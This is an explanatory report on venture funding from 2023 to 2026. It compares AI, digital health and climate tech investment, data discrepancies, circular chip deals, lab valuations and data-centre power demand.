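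The European Union has considered giving the developer of a new antibiotic a voucher that extends the monopoly on another drug. The developer could sell the voucher to a company with a best-selling drug. Critics object that patients who need that drug would wait longer for a cheaper version and in effect pay for the antibiotic.

The timing of the payments also matters. Wells and colleagues estimate that a new antibiotic may need up to ten years to establish itself, during which the company has to manufacture it, run further trials and persuade hospitals to stock it. A single payment on approval might attract investors to the research but leave the company short of cash a few years later. A ten-year contract would spread the payments over this period and give banks a reason to lend. Governments have made similar commitments to buy vaccines in advance.

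### Where the medical AI money goes

American digital health startups, which sell software, devices and online care, raised $14.2 billion in 2025, according to Rock Health's *2025 year-end digital health funding overview*. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) reports that they raised another $7.4 billion in the first half of 2026, $1 billion more than in the first half of 2025. Twenty deals of $100 million or more made up 45% of that $7.4 billion. Funding was also concentrated in 2025, when the total would have been lower than in 2024 without the nine companies that raised the most (HealthLeaders, 2026).

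AI companies received 62% of the money in the first half of 2025, or about $4 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI leads the way* (2025). There is no comparable figure for 2026, because Rock Health stopped labelling startups as "AI-enabled" once nearly all of them used AI.

The largest share of digital health funding goes to office work. Rock Health's *Q3 digital health funding* (2025) shows that companies handling clinical and administrative tasks for hospitals and doctors took 42% of the total in the first nine months of 2025, or about $4.2 billion of $9.9 billion. Becker's list of the nine largest AI deals in early 2025 adds up to $1.8 billion. More than half went to Abridge, Commure, Qventus and Tennr, whose products write up consultations, handle billing, manage hospital beds and process referrals. None of the companies on the list focused mainly on diagnosis.

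Diagnosis does attract some large investments. Aidoc, whose software flags urgent findings in medical scans, raised $150 million twice in less than a year. Rock Health's totals mostly leave out companies that use AI to design drugs, but some of those companies raise very large rounds. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company, raised $600 million in March 2025, nearly twice as much as the largest deal on Becker's list. Two venture firms built Xaira in-house, as Flagship built Moderna, and it started in 2024 with over $1 billion.

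Office software suits venture funds because a hospital can try a note-writing tool on a few dozen doctors and see within weeks whether they keep using it. The value of such software to patients is less clear. Doctors who spend less time typing may see more patients or make fewer mistakes. But if billing software wins a hospital an extra $1 million from insurers, most of that is just a transfer. The insurers may buy software to resist the claims, and both sides will then have spent money without treating anyone. Investors outside the venture industry value billing highly too. In 2026 the private equity firm Thoreau Group agreed to pay $12 billion for control of Ensemble Health, which collects payments for hospitals. That was more than all American digital health startups had raised in the previous six months.

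### What patients have gained so far

The strongest evidence that medical AI helps patients comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI software that ranked the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. In later results, the AI group had about 12% fewer cancers appear between screening rounds, but this difference could be due to chance.

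This is better evidence than most medical software has, but finding more cancers is a surrogate endpoint. Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, and it will take years to learn whether fewer women die. The best-tested use of AI in medicine is therefore as hard to evaluate as a drug for early cancer. Sweden's public health system still had a reason to run the trial, because it pays for both the screening and the treatment.

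Trials of note-writing software have mostly measured benefits to doctors. In a trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one product reduced the time they spent on notes by about 10% compared with a control group, and another made no clear difference. These results do not show whether patients became healthier.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One early candidate was dropped in Phase 1, and another failed in Phase 2. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) reached a similar conclusion in September in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Some results have been encouraging. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 people with the disease, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those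 on a placebo lost some. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is due to rule on in early 2027. Its developer, Nimbus, sold it to the Japanese drugmaker Takeda for $4 billion upfront after successful Phase 2 results. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations of how molecules behave.

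AI could make drug startups much more valuable if it produced molecules that failed less often. In the earlier example, raising the Phase 2 pass rate from 33% to 50% would increase the investor's average gain from $73 million to about $127 million. Designing molecules faster would help less, because most of the time and money is spent on trials. A company with a new drug for early prostate cancer would still have to wait many years to find out whether the drug helped men live longer, while its patent was running out.

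## The AI funding boom, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now raise so much that they dominate any funding total that includes them. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised almost nine times as much in a single round as American digital health startups raised in the first half of the year ($7.4 billion).

The boom began while investors were cutting back after the record year of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and American AI companies still raised less in 2023 than in 2022. The figures below, except those in the last row, come from the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by PitchBook, a data company, and NVCA, the industry's trade association. The last row comes from NVCA (2026).

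| US venture investment, $ billions | All companies | AI companies | Everyone else | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 34% |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 36% |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 42% |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 54% |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 65% |
| 2026, to September | 515.8 | 426.6 | 89.2 | 83% |

The database Crunchbase counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, of which $242 billion went to AI (Digital Applied, 2026). Four companies received $188 billion. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) lists them as OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30.6 billion), Elon Musk's xAI ($20 billion) and the self-driving car company Waymo ($16 billion). All other AI startups shared about $54 billion, slightly less than the $58 billion that went to companies outside AI.

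Anthropic's $65 billion round was by far the largest of the second quarter. The next largest, according to KPMG (2026), were $12 billion for the American startup Prometheus and $7.4 billion for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Riley (2026) reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* that OpenAI and Anthropic together took 43% of the half-year's total.

AI's share of venture funding fell to 64% in the third quarter, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The largest rounds were $5 billion each, raised by the data company Databricks and the lab Safe Superintelligence. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion, and half of all the money went to companies founded since 2022. So the boom had spread from two labs to a few dozen companies, many of them building data centres,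 chips and robots.

### Why the counts differ

Crunchbase's totals are consistently lower than those of KPMG, the accounting firm. For 2025, Crunchbase's total was $440 billion (Riley), CB Insights' was $469 billion (*State of Venture*, 2026), and KPMG's was over $500 billion (InVenture, *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*). KPMG's first-quarter figure below comes from Bacudo's *US AI megadeals drive global VC to USD $331 billion* (2026), and its third-quarter figure comes from KPMG (2026).

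| World venture investment, $ billions | Crunchbase | KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 305 | 331 |
| Second quarter | 205 | 227 |
| Third quarter | 159 | 171 |

For the nine months, Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) cites a Crunchbase total of $679 billion, Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698 billion, and KPMG's quarterly figures add up to about $729 billion.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as venture capital. PitchBook includes direct corporate investments and deals that are partly debt. Timing also matters, because investors often pay for the largest rounds in parts. PitchBook and NVCA note that $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion had been committed earlier, so the headline figure overstated the new money. *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026) put OpenAI's round at $110 billion in early March, and by the end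 of that month it had reached $122 billion.

These gaps are small compared with the disagreement over AI's share. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at just over a quarter of world funding in 2025, while CB Insights puts it at 48%. Their totals are close (about $141 billion and $152 billion for the last quarter of 2025), so they must disagree about which companies to call AI companies. PitchBook's label is so broad that its list of the largest private companies classes the payments firm Stripe and the betting market Polymarket as AI companies, along with OpenAI. With such a definition, AI's share partly measures how many ordinary companies have started using AI, which is why Rock Health stopped labelling health startups this way.

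The upward trend is much less doubtful than the level. Bain's narrower measure rose from 7% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 and then to more than 25%, a steeper climb than PitchBook's.

### Whether AI takes money from other startups

If investors had a fixed sum to spend, every dollar invested in OpenAI would leave one less for a housing or battery startup. The amount invested in non-AI startups is a better guide to whether this happened than AI's share of the total, because the total more than doubled.

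Reuters reported in October 2025 that worldwide funding in the third quarter was $97 billion, of which AI companies took 46%. Other companies received about $52 billion, and a year later they received $57 billion. Their funding in earlier quarters can be calculated the same way, though the figures for the first two quarters of 2025 are rougher because the sources give only rounded shares.

| Funding outside AI, worldwide (Crunchbase) | 2025 | 2026 |
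|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $54 billion | $58 billion |
| Second quarter | about $47 billion | up to $61 billion |
| Third quarter | $52 billion | $57 billion |

Crunchbase has since revised its figures. International Business Times reports that AI's 64% share in the third quarter of 2026 was 14 points higher than a year before, which implies a revised 2025 share of 50%. On a total of $97 billion, that leaves $48.5 billion for companies outside AI. Deals reported late usually raise the total as well. KPMG first put funding in the third quarter of 2025 at $120.7 billion (KPMG, 2025) and later at $125.6 billion, an increase of 4%. If Crunchbase's total rose by the same proportion, companies outside AI received about $50 billion. On any of these estimates, their funding grew by 9% to 18% between 2025 and 2026, though inflation will have reduced the gain.

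US venture funding outside AI has grown every year since 2023, and $89.2 billion in nine months is a rate of about $119 billion a year. Deals under $100 million also held up in dollar terms, totaling about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, although their share of US venture investment fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026.

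Deal counts seem to contradict this. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) and KPMG both describe a sharp drop, and KPMG called the second quarter's count the lowest since 2017. But small deals often take months to reach the databases, so the count for a new quarter always looks low next to older ones. Below, the first count for each quarter comes from KPMG's report for that quarter, such as *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026), and the later count comes from the next report.

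| Number of deals worldwide | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7,579 | 9,434 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 7,981 | 10,097 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8,464 | 10,277 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8,440 | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 8,341 | |

Late reports raised the deal count for each of the first three quarters by between 21% and 27%. The first count for the third quarter of 2026 was 10% higher than the first count for the same quarter of 2025. Dominguez reports a fall of 23%, which is about what one would expect from comparing a first count with a complete one, but doesn't say how the figure was calculated.

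New companies are also finding investors. PitchBook and NVCA estimate that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set an annual record if it continued. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* had already put 2025 close to the 2021 peak. Some of these companies' founders may be on their second or third startup, so the count is weak evidence of whether investors are backing first-time founders.

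### Where other startups may be losing out

Startups outside AI have a harder time raising a second round. Among American companies that raised their first round in 2025, 6.9% of those outside AI had raised a second by the middle of 2026, compared with 12.1% of those in AI. This may be because AI companies are growing faster. But a startup outside AI is in the position of Project A, the made-up company that could pass its first test and still find nobody to pay for the next one.

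Some investors who used to fund later rounds are now making fewer deals. PitchBook and NVCA use the term "crossover investors" for mutual funds, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and others that mostly buy listed shares but sometimes invest in private companies. These investors took part in rounds worth $325 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, but the number of their deals fell to its lowest since 2019. PitchBook and NVCA say this has hurt growing companies that once relied on such investors for funding until an exit. Lending to American startups also fell, from 1,119 loans in all of 2025 to 280 in the first half of 2026. Late reporting probably explains part of that fall, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

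Fundraising by venture firms is also concentrated. American funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and funds of at least $500 million took 78% of it. Only 81 first-time funds closed. Three firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, raised 48% of the total in the first half of the year. Robbins (2026) reports in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* that New York has overtaken the Bay Area in fund closings by newer managers for the first time in 20 years.

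AI can't be the main cause of the shortage of new funds, because the number of first-time funds began falling well before the giant AI rounds. It peaked at 479 in 2022 and fell to 413, 285 and 146 over the next three years. PitchBook and NVCA blame the lack of exits, which has left limited partners with little cash back and made them prefer managers they know. The shortage still affects what kind of company gets funded. Andreessen Horowitz's seven new funds average about $2 billion. A fund of that size, investing on the same pattern as the $200 million example, would need a winner worth $48 billion.

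Although funding outside AI has been flat, AI may still have crowded some of it out, because that funding might otherwise have recovered faster. American companies outside AI raised $237 billion in 2021, twice the current rate, and share prices are now near record highs. PitchBook described nearly every other field as stagnant in 2025. But 2021 was the top of a boom, when interest rates were close to zero. The source of the money invested in AI is the strongest reason to doubt that it was diverted from other fields.

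### Whether this is still venture capital

Corporations took part in American rounds worth $330 billion in the first half of 2026. That was 83% of the money in deals whose investors are known, but only 21% of the deals. The figure includes other investors' money in those rounds, so it overstates how much the corporations themselves invested. In the largest round, announced in February 2026, OpenAI said that Amazon would invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and that the chip maker Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $30 billion each. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, was one of the two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round the same month.

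Very little of this money went through traditional venture funds, the ten-year partnerships that charge 2% fees. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in PitchBook and NVCA's review, says that the largest AI investments increasingly resemble private infrastructure finance, with very large cheques, long waits and an interest in controlling access to computing. A corporation that invests $30 billion in a lab would not otherwise have put that money into small housing startups. Amazon, for example, might have bought back more of its own shares or built more data centres. AI investment therefore probably crowds out climate and housing startups mainly by competing with them for engineers and for the attention of the few investors who fund both kinds of company.

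Some investors also sell to the companies they fund. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, the lab agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud computing over eight years. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, says such exchanges of investment for cloud contracts are common, and that Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI equity in the first four months of 2026. Huxiu is a secondhand source and misstates the size of SpaceX's stock market listing by a factor of ten, so its Nvidia figure may be unreliable.

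Critics call these deals circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker is down $3 billion in cash, reports $10 billion more in sales, and holds shares with a nominal price of $10 billion. If it had chips to spare, it effectively paid $3 billion for those shares. If chips were scarce, it could have sold the same ones to another buyer for $10 billion, so the deal is an ordinary investment.

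The danger is mainly to people who read the sales figures as a sign of demand. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other telephone equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products. When those customers went bankrupt, the makers lost both the loans and the future sales. AI labs differ in having a great many paying customers, but an eight-year contract still depends on those customers spending much more than they do now.

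Computing takes up most of what an AI lab spends. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on it in 2024, mostly for research and training. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue that year at $3.7 billion and its loss at about $5 billion, which implies that computing was around four-fifths of roughly $8.7 billion in total spending. If the share is still similar, most of a $122 billion funding round would go to chips, buildings and electricity, and borrowing adds to that spending. Venture-backed companies in the last stage before a listing took on over $54 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, though $20 billion of that refinanced old debt at SpaceX.

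### What a trillion-dollar price requires

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion after its May round. An investor who buys shares in a $1 trillion company and hopes for a tenfold return needs it to reach $10 trillion. That is nearly twice the combined $5.3 trillion valuation of all 945 private American startups worth over $1 billion in mid-2026. If new shares later shrink the investor's stake by a fifth, the company has to reach $12.5 trillion. A $10 trillion company valued at 25 times its yearly profit earns $400 billion a year.

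Few investors in these late rounds can be expecting an enormous gain. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that returns in late rounds cluster around the middle, with less risk than in early rounds and much less chance of an enormous gain. An investor who buys at a $1 trillion valuation and sells at $2 trillion, the value that Huxiu says Anthropic is aiming for when it lists, has done very well. But that gain is like one from buying shares in a large listed company, and it has little to do with venture capital's power law.

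One very successful company can still make an early investor's fund profitable, and AI has made the largest wins larger. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old company that makes a coding tool, for $60 billion in shares. If first-round investors still owned 12%, their stake was worth $7.2 billion, more than twelve times what the $200 million fund needed from its best company. Outcomes like this are why so many new AI companies can raise a first round.

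The entry price has risen too. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company was worth $83 million before its Series A, compared with $44 million for the median company outside AI. An $8 million investment buys 8.8% of the AI company and 15.4% of the other, so the AI company has to end up worth 1.75 times as much to give the fund the same return.

### The wrong kind of AI

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo accept that AI could be very useful but doubt that private investors will fund the most useful kind. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) they distinguish technology that automates tasks people already do from technology that creates new tasks in which people are productive or makes workers better at their existing ones. They argue that companies have leaned too far towards automation, which has held down wages and the demand for labour without raising productivity much.

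A profitable choice can be bad for society. In a made-up example, a company pays $60,000 a year to employ someone in customer support, and an AI system can do the same job for $55,000. Replacing the worker saves the company $5,000. Suppose the worker's next job, after a long search, produces only $45,000 of value. Society has then spent $55,000 on computing and engineers to gain $45,000 of work elsewhere, a loss of $10,000. A tool that helped the same worker answer harder questions might have been worth $4,000 a year after its cost. The company gains more by replacing the worker, but everyone else would be better off with the tool.

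The result depends on the gap between $60,000 and $45,000. Such a gap appears whenever a wage is higher than what the worker could earn or produce elsewhere, and the US tax system widens it by taxing wages more heavily than equipment and software. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the ambitions of the largest technology companies, whose businesses depend on replacing labour with software. The power law probably also encourages startups to replace labour, since a startup that can replace a whole occupation can tell investors that its market is that occupation's entire wage bill.

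One objection is that plenty of commercial AI helps workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose employer gave them software that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more. The company bought the software because it was profitable, without any tax reform. But the software predated ChatGPT and could not have handled the conversations alone. Current systems can handle many of them, so a company can now choose to replace agents instead of helping them.

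The labour market in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Chambless reports that technology companies had announced nearly 125,000 job cuts by the end of May and attributed a growing share of them to AI, though a company can also cite AI to make cuts it already wanted look better. Unemployment in the sector was below the national average. Over 47% of software development job advertisements mentioned AI in April, up from 29% in January 2025. Dominguez cites a finding by Anthropic that by August its agents were working six hours for every human hour, which could mean that each person was getting far more done or that fewer people were beginning to be needed.

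### How large the benefits might be

Acemoglu also estimated the gain for the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4%. The result is a 0.66% rise in productivity over the decade, which is tiny compared with the sums investors are spending.

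Acemoglu's method is sound within its limits, but its inputs are out of date. The savings estimates come from experiments with the models of 2022 and 2023, which couldn't complete long jobs on their own. If AI took over three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same multiplication would give about 4%. The method also leaves out new products and faster research, which Acemoglu discusses separately and expects to add little.

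Defenders of the boom mostly argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for something like electricity that improves many industries at once, and that much of the social benefit of such technologies comes from uses their developers never planned. The standard example in science is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developer, DeepMind, released free predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Venture capital helped start DeepMind in London, but Google had owned the company for years when it built AlphaFold and funded that work.

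Direct investment in science and medicine is much smaller than investment in the labs building general models. The largest example KPMG gives from the second quarter of 2026 is Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion to design drugs, about 3% of the size of Anthropic's round. *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025) reported that all healthcare and biotechnology companies raised $15.8 billion, roughly a third of what AI companies raised that quarter. These totals understate the medical benefit of AI investment if a general model turns out to be good at chemistry.

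Evidence from customers is encouraging but not decisive. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its index were paying for AI in September 2026, according to Dominguez, but that spending per company had levelled off. That could be because models became cheaper or because customers ran out of good uses for them. Lower prices would help the public but could hurt the labs' investors. If competition keeps pushing prices down, users will keep most of the value, as they usually have with past innovations, and the labs may never earn the $400 billion a year that a $10 trillion company needs.

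### If the boom ends

PitchBook and NVCA warn that today's high prices depend on a single theme, AI, so disappointing growth there would pull down prices everywhere. They also warn that even if AI succeeds, a few companies will collect most of the returns, and investors who backed many companies at high prices will lose money on most of them.

The last boom shows that losses can take years to surface. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell privately for 59.1% less than they did then. Public investors have also been sceptical of new technology shares. Of the ten largest American technology listings before 2026, only three were above their offer price a year later. The AI chip maker Cerebras opened at more than double its offer price in 2026 but fell below the offer price within months.

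Debt could make an AI downturn worse for venture funds than the internet bust was. Dominguez cites reporting that bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yield 15%, while its business needs a rate closer to 6%. Interest on $10 billion of borrowing would be $1.5 billion a year at 15%, compared with $600 million at 6%. Another data-centre company, Firmus, has called off its listing. These companies buy from the chip makers that invest in the AI labs, and the labs are in turn their customers, so financial trouble at one company would spread to others.

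A crash would also leave less behind than the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s did, because cable works for decades while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones come out. The buildings and their grid connections would last, as would the published models and the methods for training them. A bankrupt lab's best model would still be valuable to whoever bought it.

### Who owns the gains

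OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest labs, are public benefit corporations, an unusual structure that their founders present as a way to turn private gains to public purposes. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they normally need to own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company. xAI dropped its public benefit status in 2024, about a year after adopting it, and few people noticed until CNBC reported it in 2025.

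Giving a nonprofit shares and votes in an AI company is a firmer way to direct money to socially useful problems. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's board and received about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI. New funding rounds have since reduced its percentage, but even a 20% stake would have been worth about $170 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, making the foundation one of the richest in the world.

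Anthropic relies more on individual giving. A trust whose members hold no shares in the company elects most of its board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. If the seven co-founders together held 10% of a company worth $965 billion, their pledge would come to about $77 billion.

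These sums could pay for a lot of work that venture funds won't support, such as 18-year prevention trials or antibiotics that are kept in reserve. But they exist mostly on paper, and a fall in AI share prices would shrink them just as other funding was falling. A foundation that owns a fifth of a lab also loses money if the lab slows down for safety, so its board has to weigh the foundation's mission against its endowment.

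How much the pledges matter depends on how much of AI's value the labs keep. If they keep 2 or 3 cents of each dollar, as Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, users will get most of the benefit through low prices, and the founders would add little even by giving away everything they made. If AI replaces many workers and the labs receive much of what used to be wages, donations and taxes would become the main way for the public to share in the gains. Unlike taxes, which voters decide on, the donations would be up to a few founders and trustees.

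## Climate startups and the power demand of data centres

AI companies spend most of their money on computing, which needs electricity, so they are possible customers for startups with new ways of generating or storing clean power. They also compete with climate startups for investors. Whether the AI boom has helped or hurt a climate startup depends largely on what the startup makes.

### From the 2021 peak to 2026

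Climate tech, the newer name for cleantech, also covers startups that help people adapt to climate change. Climate tech funding peaked in 2021, as did venture funding overall. *Climate Tech VC Trends* (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026) gives PitchBook's worldwide figures.

| | Raised, $ billions | Deals | Average per deal, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60.1 | 3,088 | 19 |
| 2022 | 58.7 | 3,243 | 18 |
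| 2023 | 51.0 | 3,320 | 15 |
| 2024 | 42.0 | 2,958 | 14 |
| 2025 | 43.3 | 2,261 | 19 |
| 2026, to March | 14.3 | 538 | 27 |

Funding fell 30% between 2021 and 2024 and then began to recover, but with far fewer deals. Deals reported late explain only a little of the drop in deal numbers. In February 2026, MacDonagh's *Climate Tech VC Trends* (2026) counted 2,130 deals for 2025. Within two months the count had risen to 2,261, still a third below 2023. Estimates of the funding slump vary widely. PwC's *State of Climate Tech 2023* (2023) put the 2023 fall in startup funding at 40.5%, while PitchBook's figures show a fall of 13%.

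Energy startups led the recovery. In 2024 they raised $9.4 billion, more than makers of electric cars and batteries for the first time since 2020, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Geothermal funding nearly tripled to $558 million, and nuclear funding nearly doubled to $1.9 billion. In 2025 nuclear companies received a fifth of climate venture funding. An analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, quoted in Energy Connects' *Global Investors Are Pouring More Money into Climate Tech*, attributed much of that to "the AI hype".

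Climate startups' share of all venture money fell from 10.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.3% a year later, but only because the AI labs' enormous rounds inflated the total. Climate startups raised 46% more money than a year earlier, and their share of deals stayed the same.

### What the data centres add

Climate tech investment reached $40.5 billion in 2025, up 8% on 2024, according to figures from the data company Currence (formerly Sightline Climate) cited in Trellis' *Climate tech investment in 2026*. Growth then sped up, and startups raised $26.1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026) in Currence's newsletter, CTVC.

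Developers of low-carbon data centres took 34% of climate tech funding, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ESG Today's *Climate Tech Funding Surges on Data Center Demand for Power* (2026). The share going to all other climate tech companies therefore fell from 97% to 66%.

| $ billions | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre developers | 0.5 | 8.9 | more than 15-fold |
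| All other climate startups | 16.3 | 17.2 | +5% |
| Total | 16.8 | 26.1 | +55% |

Nearly all the growth came from data centres, and most of that from two companies. DayOne raised $4.5 billion and Nscale raised $2 billion. Without those two rounds, the total would have grown by 16%.

The 5% growth figure is probably too low. Currence first put its total for the first half of 2025 at $13.2 billion, as Stone reported in *Study* at the time. The later growth rate implies that Currence has since raised that total to about $16.8 billion, presumably largely because of late reports. The 2026 total is still a first count. If late reports add a tenth to the money raised outside data centres, its growth will be 16% instead of 5%.

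Net Zero Insights, another data company, counts loans as well as shares and found that funding fell to $41.3 billion in the half-year, from $43.6 billion a year earlier, according to Latitude Media (2026). About a quarter of the latest total was debt. The data companies also seem to disagree about whether to count data centres. Net Zero Insights' figure of $7.5 billion for Series C and later rounds probably leaves out DayOne's $4.5 billion, because including it would leave only $3 billion for all other late rounds worldwide.

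The most recent figures, for the third quarter of 2026, are also from Net Zero Insights. Sustainability Online's *Climate tech funding stood at $19.6 billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that total funding fell 7.6% from the previous quarter, but equity investment rose 17% to $15.8 billion, about 26% more than a year earlier. There were 686 deals, the fewest in any quarter since 2021. Companies developing "firm" power, which is available at any hour, raised about $6.3 billion in 17 rounds, or nearly a third of the money in 2.5% of the deals.

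### Whether a data centre belongs in the count

The three largest data-centre developers in Currence's total have different claims to be climate companies. SB Energy builds data centres together with its own solar panels and batteries. Nscale puts its data centres in places with a steady surplus of renewable power. DayOne aims to use only renewable energy by 2030, so until then some of its power may come from coal or gas.

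A data centre's effect on emissions depends on where its electricity comes from and what would have happened otherwise. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so running the data centre on gas would emit roughly 350,000 tonnes a year.

| Source of the data centre's power | Compared with no data centre | Compared with a data centre that runs on gas |
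|---|---|---|
| A new clean plant that nobody would otherwise have built | no change | 350,000 tonnes less |
| Surplus wind power that would have gone to waste | no change | 350,000 tonnes less |
| An existing clean plant, whose old customers switch to gas | 350,000 tonnes more | no change |

In all of these cases, the data centre can at best avoid adding to emissions. Investors who count the 350,000 tonnes as a saving are assuming that somebody would have built the data centre anyway. That is often reasonable, given how fast AI companies are expanding. But Currence says clean power appeals to developers partly because it can arrive sooner than gas turbines, which have long waiting lists. If solar panels let a data centre open two years early, they save no emissions in those two years, because without them it would not have been running yet.

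The power that climate startups provide may also be less clean than the "climate" label implies. Oklo, a nuclear startup, is planning a campus in Ohio with backing from Meta, Facebook's owner. According to CTVC's *Back to school* (2026), the campus would have 150 megawatts of nuclear power, 300 of fuel cells and 300 of gas, so nuclear would make up a fifth of the capacity.

It makes sense to include companies that sell clean power to data centres in the total, but not the data centres themselves, which only buy the power. A geothermal plant cuts emissions wherever it replaces gas, whoever buys its electricity.

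*When Do AI and Emerging Technologies Shape Climate Investment?* (Cao, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find climate projects in established companies' press releases. Projects involving general-purpose infrastructure earned a financial return but had no measurable effect on the environment. Projects involving specialised environmental technology had, on average, neither a financial return nor a measurable environmental effect. The study doesn't cover startups, but it gives another reason for caution, because announcing a climate project doesn't guarantee an environmental benefit.

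### Fervo, X-energy and a customer for clean power

Van den Heuvel and Popp attributed the failures of the first clean-energy boom to weak demand, which data centres may since have strengthened. *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (Rozmaryn, 2026) gives the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as an example. Its owners shut a working reactor in 2019 because it couldn't compete on price. Five years later Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years, and the plant is now being prepared to restart. Rozmaryn, who works with energy and climate companies, attributes the change to the new buyer, since the reactor itself was the same.

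Fervo, a geothermal company, is the clearest case among startups. Ordinary geothermal plants need hot rock that already has water flowing through it, which is rare. Fervo uses methods from shale drilling to drill down and then sideways through hot, dry rock, open cracks between the wells and pump water through to collect the heat. This produces clean electricity day and night, but the early wells are expensive.

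A made-up example shows why a data centre might pay for this when other customers wouldn't. Suppose geothermal power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than grid power. The 100-megawatt data centre would then pay about $26 million extra a year. If it would take in $1 billion a year by renting out its computers, a month's delay costs it about $83 million in sales, more than three years of the extra cost. A developer who would otherwise have to wait for a grid connection therefore has a strong reason to pay the premium, which a household choosing between two electricity suppliers doesn't have.

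Fervo listed on the stock market in May 2026 and raised $1.9 billion. Rozmaryn gives $2.2 billion, which probably includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had the right to buy. The shares rose 35% on their first day, and Fervo then signed a new power deal with Google. X-energy, which designs small nuclear reactors, had listed in April at a value of $11.9 billion. A fund with a 12% stake would have held shares worth $1.4 billion, more than twice what the example fund needed from its best company. But X-energy was founded in 2009, so a ten-year fund that invested at the start would have reached the end of its term before the listing.

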